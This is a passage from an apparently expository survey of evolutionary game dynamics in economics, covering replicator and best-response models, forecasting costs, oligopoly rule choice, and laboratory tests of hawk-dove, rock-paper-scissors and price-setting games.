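The shop and the others all choose B, so the forecast comes true. This holds whenever r is below 2. By contrast, no shop leaves B, because even if all shops were expected to move to A as soon as they could, A's average share would be 1/(2 + r), and A would be worth less than 2.

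The same calculation from other starting points shows how the outcome depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate r | All shops must end with B | Either outcome is possible | All shops must end with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A starts below 52% | 52% to 100% | Never |
| 1 | Below 62.5% | 62.5% to 100% | Never |
| 10 | Below 73% | 73% to 82% | Above 82% |
| Replicator equation | Below 75% | Only at exactly 75% | Above 75% |

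As r rises, the future matters less and the replicator threshold returns. With little discounting, Matsui and Matsuyama's theorem for games with two strategies implies that the favoured equilibrium is the one where everyone uses the strategy that does better when the other player is equally likely to choose either. Here that strategy is B, although each shop earns 4 if all use A and only 3 if all use B. With foresight, shops can abandon the better outcome because each expects the others to do so.

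The model allows this move but does not predict it. If all shops expect A to last, A is worth 4 and it does last. The outcome depends on the starting share under the replicator equation, but over much of the range here it depends on the shops' forecasts. The model doesn't explain how thousands of shops come to share one forecast. This is a serious gap for practical prediction, though the model may accurately describe markets in which confidence can collapse.

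A shared, correct forecast is also difficult to compute. Mean-field games, in which each of a vast number of agents optimises against the distribution that all of them produce together, usually require one equation that runs forwards from today's shares and another that runs backwards from future payoffs. Yoshioka (2026), in *Forward-looking evolutionary game dynamics subject to exploration cost*, avoids the backward equation with a simpler kind of foresight. Agents look ahead to their own later switches but assume that everyone else's shares will stay as they are now. In the replicator version, each strategy has a forward-looking value that replaces its payoff:

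valueᵢ = payoffᵢ + (1/(2δη)) Σⱼ xⱼ [valueⱼ − valueᵢ]₊²

The discount rate is δ, and η depends on how much agents can spend on searching for better options. The added term is the benefit of being able to switch to a better option later. With both parameters at 1, the coffee brands with payoffs of 5, 4 and 2 have values of about 5, 4.08 and 2.85. The worst brand's value exceeds its payoff by the most, because its buyers expect to leave it. Its share therefore shrinks more slowly than under the ordinary equation, at 105% of its size per unit of time instead of 160%. When δ is very large, the added term disappears and the equation reduces to the myopic one.

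Yoshioka tested the model on a shared natural resource whose yield falls as average harvesting rises. Any distribution of effort with an average of one quarter is an equilibrium. In the replicator version, average effort was almost exactly 0.25 at discount rates of both 1 and 100 million, but the spread of effort between people differed between the two rates. Yoshioka's text contradicts itself on whether far-sighted or short-sighted people are more likely to harvest little, so the direction of this difference is unclear. The agents couldn't produce a collapse like that of the shared ordering system, since they never expect others to change strategy.

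*Discrete Dynamics in Evolutionary Games* (Gomes, 2012) mixes perfect forecasters with people who predict next period's shares from the replicator equation, using either current or old data. The next share is a weighted average of everyone's predictions. Perfect forecasters predict that average exactly, so their term cancels, and the path depends only on how the others divide between current and old data. Forecasters in this model receive no payoff for predicting correctly.

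### Paying for a forecast

In real markets, a good forecast takes time or money. In *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators* (1980), John Conlisk examined competition between people who bear this cost and people who copy for free. He concluded that optimisers need not drive imitators out, since imitators save the cost of optimising.

Later models made the two types compete for population share. Branch and McGough (2006) compare two of these models in *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*. In Sethi and Franke's model (1995), a rule close to the replicator equation governs the shares of rational forecasters and of people who adapt their forecasts to past errors. The rational forecasters die out unless there are random shocks, in which case some remain. In Brock and Hommes's model (1997), producers choose between forecasting rules by the logit formula,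 and prices can fluctuate chaotically when producers respond strongly to differences in profit. A drawback of the logit formula is that some producers keep paying for the rational forecast even when the price is steady and last season's price predicts it perfectly.

Branch and McGough removed that feature by using a replicator rule in Brock and Hommes's market. Growers decide how much to plant one season before they sell. A share q of them pays a cost C to know next season's price exactly, and the rest expect the present price to continue. Let p be the price's deviation from its steady level. If the price rises by one unit, demand falls by B. If growers expect a price one unit higher, they plant b more. Setting supply equal to demand gives the next price:

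p(next) = −p × (1 − q)b/(B + qb)

Suppose b is 2 and B is 1. If nobody forecasts, every deviation doubles and changes sign, because a high price leads to overplanting. If everybody forecasts, the price returns to its steady level at once. Deviations grow when fewer than a quarter of growers forecast, and shrink when more do.

A forecaster earns (b/2)(p(next) − p)² − C more than a naive grower, so with C at 1, forecasting pays only when the price moves by more than 1. Each season, the less profitable method loses a percentage of its users, and that percentage rises with the profit gap. With the switching rule's speed parameter at 2, a market that starts with 10% forecasters develops as follows.

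| Season | Price deviation | Growers who forecast for the next season |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | 10% |
| 2 | +0.73 | 29% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 62% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 28% |
| 7 | −0.12 | 7% |
| 9 | −0.35 | 2% |
| 11 | −1.21 | 76% |

Large price swings make forecasting profitable. As more growers forecast, prices steady, and growers stop paying for forecasts that are now of little use. Once few forecast, the swings return. Branch and McGough proved that when b is greater than B, neither method dies out, even without random shocks. Their simulations with these slopes produced a cycle of 18 seasons at a speed of 1.9 and one of 36 seasons at 1.935, but they found no repeating pattern at 2.3.

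If b is smaller than B, the price settles whatever growers expect, and the forecasters disappear. Myopia then costs nothing in the long run.

Forecasting wouldn't take over the growers' market even if it were free, because once more than a quarter of growers forecast, the price swings die away and both methods earn the same. It can take over if something keeps moving the price. Suppose demand shifts at random each season with variance σ², independently of earlier shifts, and forecasters foresee the shifts. If everyone forecast, a forecaster's average advantage over a naive grower would be bσ²/(B + b)² − C, or 2σ²/9 − 1 with these numbers. When σ² is above 4.5, forecasting is worth its cost however many growers do it, and under the replicator equation it takes over. With smaller shocks, the two methods coexist. Branch and McGough also cite work by Araujo and Sandroni in which agents with poor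 forecasts disappear from models with perfect capital markets.

### Firms that choose between decision rules

Large firms often set output by routine. Several models therefore apply a replicator equation to the routines themselves, so the number of firms using each one depends on its profits. Droste, Hommes and Tuinstra (2002) did this for pairs of competing firms. One rule is a cheap best reply, which maximises profit assuming the rival will repeat its last output. The other costs more and gives the equilibrium output, correctly accounting for how many firms use the cheap rule. Bischi, Lamantia and Radi (2015), in *An evolutionary Cournot model with limited market knowledge*, explain the resulting fluctuations. Close to equilibrium, the cheap rule earns more because it saves the information cost, but outputs can become unstable as it spreads. The mechanism is the same as in the growers'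 market.

Whether output settles down also depends on the number of firms. With a straight demand line and a constant cost per unit, a best-replying firm cuts its output by half of any increase in its rivals' total. If all N firms produce one unit too much, each then produces (N − 1)/2 units too little. The error therefore shrinks with two firms, oscillates at a constant size with three, and grows each time with four. Bischi and colleagues report that Hommes and co-authors found broadly the same instability when firms could switch to a costly rational rule.

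A better-informed rule does not necessarily make an industry more stable. Bischi and colleagues compare best reply with a rule of thumb that ignores rivals and treats the demand curve as a straight line near the current price. If firms adjust fully each period, the equilibrium loses stability at five firms when all use the rule of thumb and at four when all use best reply.

Radi's *Walrasian versus Cournot behavior in an oligopoly of boundedly rational firms* compares best reply with price-taking, in which a firm ignores its own effect on the price. Neither rule is forward-looking. Suppose four firms face a price of 100 minus total output, and producing q units costs 3q². If all take the price as given, each produces 10 and earns 300. If one firm switches to best reply, it produces 8.75, which raises the price to 61.25 and its profit to 306.25. Its three rivals now earn 312.50 each, so an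 imitator comparing the firms would copy the price-takers. If all four used best reply, each would earn about 331.

The usual discrete-time replicator formula needs changing for such models, because a large enough loss would give a rule a negative share. Bischi and Sbragia (2023), in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Heterogenous Oligopolies for the Exploitation of Renewable Natural Resources*, recommend multiplying each share by e^(β × profit) and then rescaling so the shares add up to one. The intensity of choice, β, measures how strongly firms react to profit differences. At zero the shares never change, and at infinity every firm adopts the more profitable rule at once. With β at 0.1, the best-reply share in the example falls from 25% to about 15% in one period.

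Price-taking takes over only if outputs settle when every firm uses it. If the price falls by b per unit of output, each firm's costs are cq² and there are N firms, a deviation from the equilibrium output is multiplied by −bN/(2c) each period. With b = 1, c = 3 and four firms, this factor is −2/3, and Radi shows that price-taking takes over. With c = 1.5 it is −4/3, and the price-taking equilibrium is unstable. Firms may then keep using both rules, in fluctuating proportions. If firms react more strongly to profits, the fluctuations can end with every firm using best reply and producing the equilibrium output. An economist who observes that output therefore can't infer that the firms calculated it.

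### A stable mix of traders

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* reaches a steadier conclusion about traders. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that irrational traders lose money to rational ones and eventually leave the market. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, a share x of traders follows disciplined rules and the rest rely on emotion, rules of thumb or trends. Their payoffs are:

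disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ_R

others: c + dx − κ_N

The letters a and c stand for basic payoffs, and κ_R and κ_N for costs. The term b(1 − x) means that disciplined traders gain from the mispricing that the others cause. The term dx means that the others gain from the more accurate prices that disciplined traders bring. Setting the payoffs equal gives the surviving mix:

x* = [(a + b − c) − (κ_R − κ_N)]/(b + d)

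If b + d is positive and x* lies between 0 and 1, the market reaches this mix from any starting point where both types are present. In the paper's example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, and disciplined trading costs 0.4 while the alternative costs nothing. The share of disciplined traders is then 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. If computer trading cut their cost to zero, their share would rise to 62.5%. Disciplined traders would drive out the others only if their strategy were cheaper by at least 0.6.

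If b + d is negative, each type makes trading harder for the other, and x* becomes a tipping point. In the paper's second example, x* is again 37.5%, so disciplined traders take over if their share starts above that level and disappear if it starts below. The paper suggests that the sign of b + d could change if many traders used similar data and models and crowded into the same trades.

The disciplined traders do not forecast anything in this model. They differ from the others only in their payoff formula, and the model assumes those formulas without deriving them from prices. The mix of traders can settle because, under these formulas, a trader's payoff depends only on the current number of traders of each type. A grower's payoff also depends on last season's price, which leads naive growers to overplant or underplant again.

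## Laboratory tests of the predicted paths

The replicator equation predicts that some groups settle at a mixture of strategies, some split into opposite camps and others keep cycling between strategies. Economists have checked these predictions with small groups of volunteers whose pay depends on their choices. In a laboratory they can fix the payoffs, which nobody can do in a real market, and record every change of strategy. The main drawback is that the groups are so small that one person can noticeably change a strategy's share, by about eight percentage points in a group of 12. The equation can therefore at best describe the average path of many groups.

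Other rules make many of the same predictions as the replicator equation. With two strategies, all rules under which the higher-payoff strategy spreads predict the same direction of change at any moment and differ only in speed. Economists call such rules sign-preserving. A result supports the replicator equation in particular only if other rules predict something different.

### Hawks and doves

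In the hawk-dove game, each player either insists on a good deal, like a hawk, or gives way, like a dove. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) gives the example of a buyer and a seller bargaining over a house. In the version used in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), a hawk earns 15 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, while a dove earns 9 against another dove and 3 against a hawk. If a share s of opponents are hawks, a hawk earns 15 − 15s on average and a dove earns 9 − 6s, so hawks earn more when s is below two thirds.

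If everyone belongs to one population, the replicator equation is s′ = s(1 − s)(6 − 9s), and the hawk share goes to two thirds from any mixed start. If two populations play only against each other, with hawk shares x and y, the equations are:

x′ = x(1 − x)(6 − 9y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(6 − 9x)

The mixture is now a tipping point. Once x is above two thirds and y is below it, x keeps rising and y keeps falling until one population is all hawks, who earn 15, and the other is all doves, who earn 3.

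Earlier experiments had not settled whether people behave this way. In 1996 Friedman published tests with 10 to 16 rounds per game, in which all players chose at the same moment. With two populations, the players came within one person of the predicted split in only 14% of cases, and stayed within two people of the mixture in 81%. Van Huyck and colleagues ran up to 70 rounds of a related game and found only weak evidence of convergence with two populations. Oprea and colleagues attributed these results to the method, because the theory concerns people who revise their choices at different moments over a long time, and even 100 ordinary rounds may be too few to show long-run behavior.

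Custom software let participants switch strategies at any time and see the effect at once. Seven of the eight sessions had 12 people, and every session had 20 two-minute periods. In ten of the periods each person played against everyone else, and in the other ten each of two groups of six played only against the other group. Participants never learned which arrangement was in use, and the computer chose their starting strategies at random in every period.

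With one population, the average hawk share reached about 67% within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, it first rose to two thirds or higher and then fell about halfway to the predicted 50%. The difference in hawk share between the more hawkish group and the other grew to about 60 percentage points by the end of the period. With one population the difference was 23 points, close to the 21 or so expected by chance. With two populations, on average one of the six people in the hawkish group still played dove, and between one and two of the six in the dovish group still played hawk.

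Every sign-preserving rule predicts these results. The replicator equation also predicts that the population with more hawks at the start becomes the hawkish one. Other sign-preserving rules guarantee this only when one population starts above two thirds hawks and the other below. If both start below, hawks spread in both, and under these other rules the population that started with fewer hawks can overtake the other if it reacts faster.

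When the random starting choices put one group above two thirds and the other below, in the same arrangement as the previous period's outcome, the groups returned to that outcome about 90% of the time. When the arrangement was reversed, they returned only about half the time. Other starting choices had no detectable effect, and the groups nearly always returned to the previous outcome. The results therefore did not support the replicator equation's extra prediction, but the test was weak because there were only 58 usable periods and participants remembered the previous one.

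### Populations that partly mix

Traders may bargain both with people from their own village and with visitors. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2016) studies this kind of mixed interaction by varying κ, the weight on a player's payoff from the other population. The payoff from her own population has weight 1 − κ. At κ = 0 each population plays only within itself, and at κ = 1 the two play only against each other.

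The payoffs are the same as before, so hawk earns more than dove when a player's weighted share of hawkish opponents is below two thirds. Under the replicator equation, both populations should settle at two thirds hawk when κ is below a half. When κ is above two thirds, one population should become all hawk and the other all dove. Between these values, one should become all hawk and the other should contain both hawks and doves. At κ = 0.6, a member of the mixed population faces a weighted hawk share of 0.6 + 0.4y, where y is the hawk share in her own population. This equals two thirds when y is one sixth, so the predicted difference in hawk share between the populations is five sixths.

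In each of six sessions, 24 people played at all six values of κ, for 210 seconds at each value. The gaps are averages over the last minute.

| κ | Predicted gap in hawk shares | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 in all sessions |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

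The gap appears roughly where the equation predicts, but the intermediate case fits poorly. In the mixed cases, the hawk shares also tended to be below two thirds.

The thresholds depend only on the payoffs. Above κ = 2/3, everybody in the fully split state would lose by switching, so that state is stable under any rule that responds smoothly to payoffs. At the mixture, small differences between the two populations shrink when people's own group has more weight than the other group and grow when it has less. This holds whether people imitate in proportion to payoffs or follow some other sign-preserving rule. The experiment confirms a prediction that all these rules share.

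The departures at high κ came mainly from the doves. At κ = 1 the hawkish population was at least 96% hawk in every session, while the dovish population still had almost 20% hawks in several sessions. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some doves foresaw low earnings for their whole group and played hawk to push both populations towards the opposite outcome. At κ = 0.8 the populations swapped roles several times in some sessions. If this explanation is right, the equation failed because it leaves out players' foresight, and in groups of 12 one person can still hope to influence the rest.

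In both hawk-dove experiments, screens kept participants well informed about current payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues show that the predicted split can fail when people see only a few opponents and choose the best reply to that sample. Suppose playing hawk earns more whenever fewer than 90% of opponents are hawks, and that 99% of buyers are hawks and 99% of sellers are doves. Half of the people revising their strategy see one opponent, and the other half see five.

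A seller becomes a hawk if she sees even one dove among as many as five buyers, because four hawks out of five is below 90%. About 3% of revising sellers do so. A buyer becomes a dove only if she sees just one seller and that seller is a hawk, which happens to 0.5% of revising buyers. If everyone revises together, hawks among the sellers and doves among the buyers each make up 1.5% of their population after two rounds and 2.25% after four, and the split between the populations starts to break down. Under a sign-preserving rule, the same small deviations would die away.

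Arigapudi and colleagues propose repeating the experiments with participants who see only their own opponent's choice. They report that in Stephenson's 2019 attacker-defender experiment, 10% to 20% of participants switched from better-paid to worse-paid strategies even though the screen showed the exact payoffs. So even with full information, no sign-preserving rule, which allows switches only to better-paid strategies, describes every participant.

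### Rock-paper-scissors

With three strategies, the rules predict cycles of different sizes, but before 2013 experimenters had rarely seen cycles in games of the rock-paper-scissors type. Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy ran 30 groups of eight for 100 rounds, with simultaneous choices, and reported no cycles.

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) also used groups of eight, who played in periods of 180 seconds. Each person could choose any mixture of the three strategies and earned its payoff against the group. A coloured triangle, the "heat map", showed the current payoff of every possible mixture. The two main games had these payoffs:

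| Own strategy | Unstable game: payoff against rock, paper, scissors | Stable game: payoff against rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 |
| Paper | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 |
| Scissors | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 |

Both games have a single Nash equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, where every strategy earns 48. In the unstable game, a loss lowers the payoff from a draw much more than a win raises it, so under the replicator equation the shares spiral out to the edges of the triangle. If people move steadily towards the best response, the shares instead approach a smaller triangle, known as the Shapley triangle. In the stable game, a win raises the payoff more than a loss lowers it, and both rules lead to the equilibrium.

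Some groups could change their mixture of strategies instantly, while for others the software moved it gradually, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. In other treatments, the period consisted of 20 rounds with simultaneous choices. A third game reversed the order in which the strategies beat each other.

Gradual adjustment produced the clearest cycles, about 10 to 12 in each of the sample periods that Cason and colleagues plotted. They ran in the predicted direction, and the other way in the reversed game. Instant adjustment produced faster, more jagged cycles. In the stable game, the group crossed a reference line in the predicted direction 24 times per period on average, and about six times in the opposite direction. When play was in rounds, the stable game had no consistent cycles, which helps to explain why earlier experimenters missed the cycles.

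Cycles were larger in the unstable game in every treatment, as both best response and the replicator equation predict, but their size fits best response better. Cason and colleagues measured size as the squared distance between the group's mixture and the equilibrium, averaged over time. In every treatment the cycles were smaller than the Shapley triangle, which has a size of 0.187. A replicator path should have been far larger, because it spends more and more of its time near the corners, where the whole group plays one strategy. The squared distance is 0.375 at the scissors corner and 0.875 at the rock and paper corners.

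Earnings also fit the Shapley triangle better than a path near the corners. Average earnings in the unstable games ranged from 48.8 to 50.7, much closer to the 51.1 that the triangle implies than to the 60 that participants earn near a corner, where nearly everyone draws. These averages exceeded the equilibrium payoff of 48, so circling did not leave participants worse off on average than equilibrium play.

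Best response with some random error produces smaller cycles than exact best response and fits the unstable game better. In the stable game, neither rule predicts lasting cycles, but the groups stayed about 0.10 from equilibrium even in later periods. Cason and colleagues show that large steps can keep a cycle going. In a group of eight, random individual choices can also move the shares away from equilibrium faster than they return.

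Participants had little reason to imitate one another, because someone with a heat map can find the best mixture without looking at what anyone else earned. The best-response equation describes gradual movement towards such a target. The result is therefore evidence against the replicator equation for people who can see every payoff, but weaker evidence about shoppers who learn from acquaintances.

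### Where groups move fastest

Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, tested 15 dynamics against the instant-adjustment data from this experiment. They divided the triangle of possible shares into small patches. In each patch they measured how fast the group moved on average and how strongly it rotated around the equilibrium, then compared both patterns with each dynamic's predictions.

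The rules without adjustable parameters all predict slow movement near the equilibrium and rotation in the observed direction, so these patterns did not help distinguish them. The rules could be separated by their predictions of speed elsewhere, because groups moved faster near the edges of the triangle than near the equilibrium.

The replicator equation multiplies a strategy's payoff advantage by its share, so a rare strategy spreads slowly. The projection dynamic omits this factor, and a share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average of the three payoffs. In the unstable game, suppose the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 40%, 30% and 30%. Paper then grows at a rate of 2.9 under the replicator equation and 9.4 under the projection dynamic. If rock has 90% and the others 5% each, paper's payoff is even further above average, but its growth rate falls to 0.7 under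 the replicator equation and rises to 24.9 under the projection dynamic. The units of speed are arbitrary, so the direction of each change matters, not the size of the rates.

The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured patterns for five of the rules, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Rule | Turning, unstable game | Speed, unstable game | Turning, stable game | Speed, stable game |
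|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Exact best response | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Noisy best response (logit, noise level 10) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Smith dynamic (choosing from a list) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Projection | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Of the rules without adjustable parameters, the projection dynamic performed best and the replicator equation was among the worst. This is the most direct evidence against the replicator equation in group data, but it comes from one treatment with a heat map, where participants could see that the strategy "paper" paid well without finding a player to copy. A consumer choosing from a visible list of prices or brands is in much the same position.

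### Sellers who set prices

Identical goods often sell at different prices. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, built a laboratory market based on an explanation that Burdett and Judd proposed in 1983. Every consumer wants one unit and receives one, two or three price offers at random. She buys at the lowest price unless the offers are all high enough to make it worth paying for a new set. A seller with a high price sells only to people who have seen no other offer, while a seller with a low price also sells to people who compare offers.

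If all sellers charged the same price, each could gain by charging slightly less. Once prices have fallen far enough, a seller does better by raising its price to the highest that buyers will accept and serving only uninformed buyers. The only equilibrium is a particular spread of prices, all of which earn the same profit.

In the first of the two parameter sets, two thirds of consumers see one offer and one third see two. A new search costs 0.60, which makes 1.80 the highest price that consumers accept. With 100 buyers per seller, a seller whose price is higher than a fraction u of her rivals' prices sells to

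100 × [2/3 + 2/3 × (1 − u)]

buyers. The dearest seller has 66.7 customers and earns 120 at a price of 1.80, since production costs nothing. The cheapest has 133.3 customers, so she must charge 0.90 to earn the same, and the middle seller, with 100 customers, must charge 1.20. In the second set, 80% of consumers see one offer, 10% see two and 10% see three. Equilibrium prices then run from 1.11 to 1.80, with a median of 1.48.

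Hopkins and Seymour proved in 2002 that the first equilibrium is unstable and the second stable under a broad family of adaptive rules, which includes the replicator equation and some forms of imitation and reinforcement learning. Stability depends on how sales change with a seller's price rank. In the unstable set, a seller that moves from the middle price to the lowest gains 33.3 customers, and one that moves from the middle to the highest price loses the same number. In the stable set the gain is 32.5 and the loss only 17.5, so sellers have more reason to spread out in search of the lowest position. The exact condition for stability is that the logarithm of sales curves upwards as rank changes. If it curves downwards, the equilibrium is unstable.

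Each of the 39 markets had six people acting as sellers (five in one market), while a computer simulated the buyers. In nine markets the sellers were business professionals averaging 13 years of work experience. Sellers could change their prices at any time during periods of 90 or 150 seconds, using a slider that ran from 0 to 1.80. The software let prices change almost instantly in some periods and more slowly in others. In 23 markets, each seller saw her rivals' prices and a line showing her own profit at every possible price. In eight markets she saw the rivals' prices without the line, and in another eight she saw neither.

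Because a distribution of prices can change in many ways, Cason and colleagues tracked only its median and its interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They plotted the median horizontally and the range vertically. Computer simulations of the unstable market with slightly noisy best response produced clockwise loops. While sellers undercut each other, the median falls and the range narrows. A few sellers then jump to high prices, which widens the range. As others follow, the median rises and the range narrows again.

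To detect such loops in real data, they drew a line from the average point of each period straight down to the horizontal axis. The path crosses this line clockwise when the median falls past its average while prices are close together. The rotation index is the number of clockwise crossings minus the number of anticlockwise ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if all crossings are clockwise and about 0 if there is no consistent direction. The size of a cycle is the typical distance between the average point and the points where the path crosses the line.

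The ranges below cover the three adjustment speeds.

| | Stable set | Unstable set |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium median price | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Median price, full information | 1.47–1.50 | 1.32–1.34 |
| Median price, limited information | 1.53–1.55 | 1.36–1.39 |
| Rotation index, full information | 0.58–0.59 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Rotation index, limited information | 0.39–0.48 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Cycle size, full information | 0.09–0.10 | 0.12–0.15 |
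| Cycle size, limited information | 0.08–0.09 | 0.11–0.13 |

Prices cycled clockwise in every treatment. The cycles were 17% to 67% larger with the unstable set, which agrees with the theorem. Contrary to the theorem, the cycles also persisted with the stable set and were about as regular in the second half of a period as in the first. With the stable set, the distribution of prices over a whole period was close to equilibrium, but the prices at any one moment usually were not.

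Professionals' cycles were somewhat less regular than students', but not significantly smaller. Business experience did not remove the cycles, at least over periods of about two minutes.

Sellers never saw their rivals' profits, and in eight markets they did not see their rivals' prices either. Those eight markets still cycled, even though proportional imitation and the dissatisfaction rule both require sellers to see something of what others are doing. If the replicator equation applied there, it could only have come from sellers learning from their own profits.

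The sellers showed little sign of forecasting. A seller who expected the current best price to move might have gone well past it, but sellers who moved towards that price did this in fewer than 5% of cases. Cason and colleagues leave open how much a program that tracked the cycle could earn, so their experiment does not show how much the sellers could have gained by forecasting.

### Why similar cycles fit different rules

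Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, fitted the replicator equation to cycles in continuous strategies such as prices. They used two data sets from the price experiment, one for the stable set and one for the unstable set, and four from a 2026 experiment by Charness, Friedman, Gong and Smith, whose players chose positions on a line. They divided the range of choices into 10 to 100 intervals and worked out how the equation behaves near the Nash equilibrium, where motion breaks down into component cycles. In the main cycle, a single cluster of popular choices moves through the whole range and then starts again. For each pair of intervals, they compared the predicted rotation with the measured one.

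The main cycle was statistically significant in all 60 combinations of data set and number of intervals. It also predicted a reversal in the location game, where one payoff setting gave many small downward moves and a few large jumps up, and another gave many small upward moves and a few large jumps down. Together, the components explained 30% to 89% of the variation in rotation with 10 intervals and 6% to 50% with 100. The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every pair of intervals as a separate observation, although one price change affects many pairs.

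The fit does not show that the replicator equation works better than other dynamics. Wang and colleagues used only the replicator version because, they note, earlier studies with other dynamics found no significant difference in the structure of the cycles.

The algebra in the 2013 rock-paper-scissors paper shows why other rules can fit equally well. Close to equilibrium, the replicator equation multiplies small deviations by a matrix M to give their rate of change. Logit best response multiplies them by λM − I instead, where λ measures how accurately people choose and I is the identity matrix. The component cycles keep the same shape, but their speed is multiplied by λ and a growth rate of k becomes λk − 1. The match is approximate because noise shifts the equilibrium a little. Both rules therefore predict nearly the same pattern, so the shape of the cycle is not enough to distinguish them.

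In principle, the growth of a cycle can distinguish the replicator equation from logit best response. In the unstable rock-paper-scissors game, the group always moves away from equilibrium under the replicator equation, but under logit best response it does so only if λ, the sensitivity of choices to payoffs, is above about 0.18. Measurements far from equilibrium are more decisive, because rare strategies spread slowly there under the replicator equation, whereas people in the rock-paper-scissors experiment adopted them quickly.

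## Laboratory tests of how individuals revise

Different rules can produce similar group behavior over time, so experimenters have also fitted rules to the choices of individual participants to learn whether people copy others, repeat what has worked, forecast from past play or look ahead.

### Replicator dynamics against belief learning

In *A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (1998), Cheung and Friedman fitted the replicator equation and a model of belief learning to the same choices. A belief learner forecasts what others will do from their past choices, then chooses a good reply. In the quality market, high quality earns more once over 40% of consumers inspect. Suppose 20% inspect in the first round, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. A firm that weights the three rounds equally expects 40% next time and has no reason to prefer either quality.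 A firm that gives each round half the weight of the one after it expects about 49% and chooses high quality. Under the replicator equation, only the latest figure, 60%, matters, and high quality spreads. None of these firms expects the trend to continue to 80%.

The data came from 18 sessions with 8 to 16 players each, covering more than 100 runs of at least ten rounds. Each player had two strategies, and each game had a single equilibrium in which both were used. Cheung and Friedman knew that the belief model fits much better when it allows for differences between players and between treatments, but they left these out so that the belief and replicator models had the same number of adjustable parameters. Belief learning still did better, by a narrow margin when everyone belonged to one population and by a large one when two populations played against each other.

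The information on the screen may have helped belief learning. *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games* (Bouchez and Friedman, 2000) describes how Friedman's laboratory ran sessions of this kind. Players saw their own payoff table. In some runs they also saw how many opponents had chosen each strategy in earlier rounds, while in the others the only history they saw was their own choices and payoffs. The screen never showed what other players had earned, which players need to know for proportional imitation. If the replicator equation described these players, it was probably because they repeated choices that had worked well for them.

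The gap may be large with two populations because the two models predict different paths there. The replicator equation predicts endless loops around the mixed equilibrium. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) point out in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* that people who best-respond to the average of all past play approach the equilibrium in games with two strategies a side. The groups' behaviour did not settle which path people follow. Bouchez and Friedman plotted the first four runs of one session with buyers and sellers. In the first run the shares seemed to spiral away from the equilibrium, in the second they looped around it twice, in the third they drifted weakly towards it, and in the fourth they seemed to spiral in.

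### Payoffs received and payoffs missed

A reinforcement learner repeats what has paid off, using only the payoffs she received, while a belief learner also considers what her other strategies would have earned. Camerer and Ho combined the two in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999). In their model, each strategy has a score, and players are more likely to choose strategies with higher scores. A chosen strategy's score rises by its whole payoff, and an unchosen one's by a fraction δ of what it would have paid. δ is 0 in pure reinforcement learning and 1 in belief learning. The estimates were generally around 0.5, and the combined model usually beat both special cases, although belief models did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

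Chmura and colleagues asked whether simulated groups of such learners behave like real groups and, separately, whether a model can predict a real person's next choice from what she has seen so far. They used 864 participants and twelve games with two strategies for each side. As in the experiments, the simulated groups had eight members who met at random for 200 rounds.

One of their models was a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to everything she has earned from it. Once her total earnings B are large compared with a single payoff, the expected change in the probability of strategy *i* in one round is approximately

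pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)/B,

where uᵢ is the payoff from *i* and ū her average payoff. This is the replicator equation again, slowing down as earnings accumulate. It did poorly on both questions. Its simulated groups were relatively far from the real ones, and it predicted individual choices no better than someone who simply knew how often all the participants had chosen each strategy.

Two other rules best reproduced the groups' choices. Under one, a player draws a few of her opponents' past choices at random and best-responds to them. Under the other, she notes after each round which strategy would have earned more and by how much, adds the difference to that strategy's total, and chooses in proportion to the totals. The best model of individual choices was derived from Camerer and Ho's and has players forget the past faster when their opponents' behaviour changes. So a rule that reproduces a group's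 choices well may still describe its members' individual choices incorrectly.

None of these models includes copying, and players who meet strangers at random have little to copy. Experiments in which participants act as competing firms offer more opportunity for imitation.

### Why copying the most profitable rival raises output

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, used one where the price is 120 divided by total output, each unit costs 10 to make, and every firm gets an extra 10 per round whatever it produces. With two firms, each produces 3 in the Nash equilibrium.

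| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 17.1 | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 15.5 |

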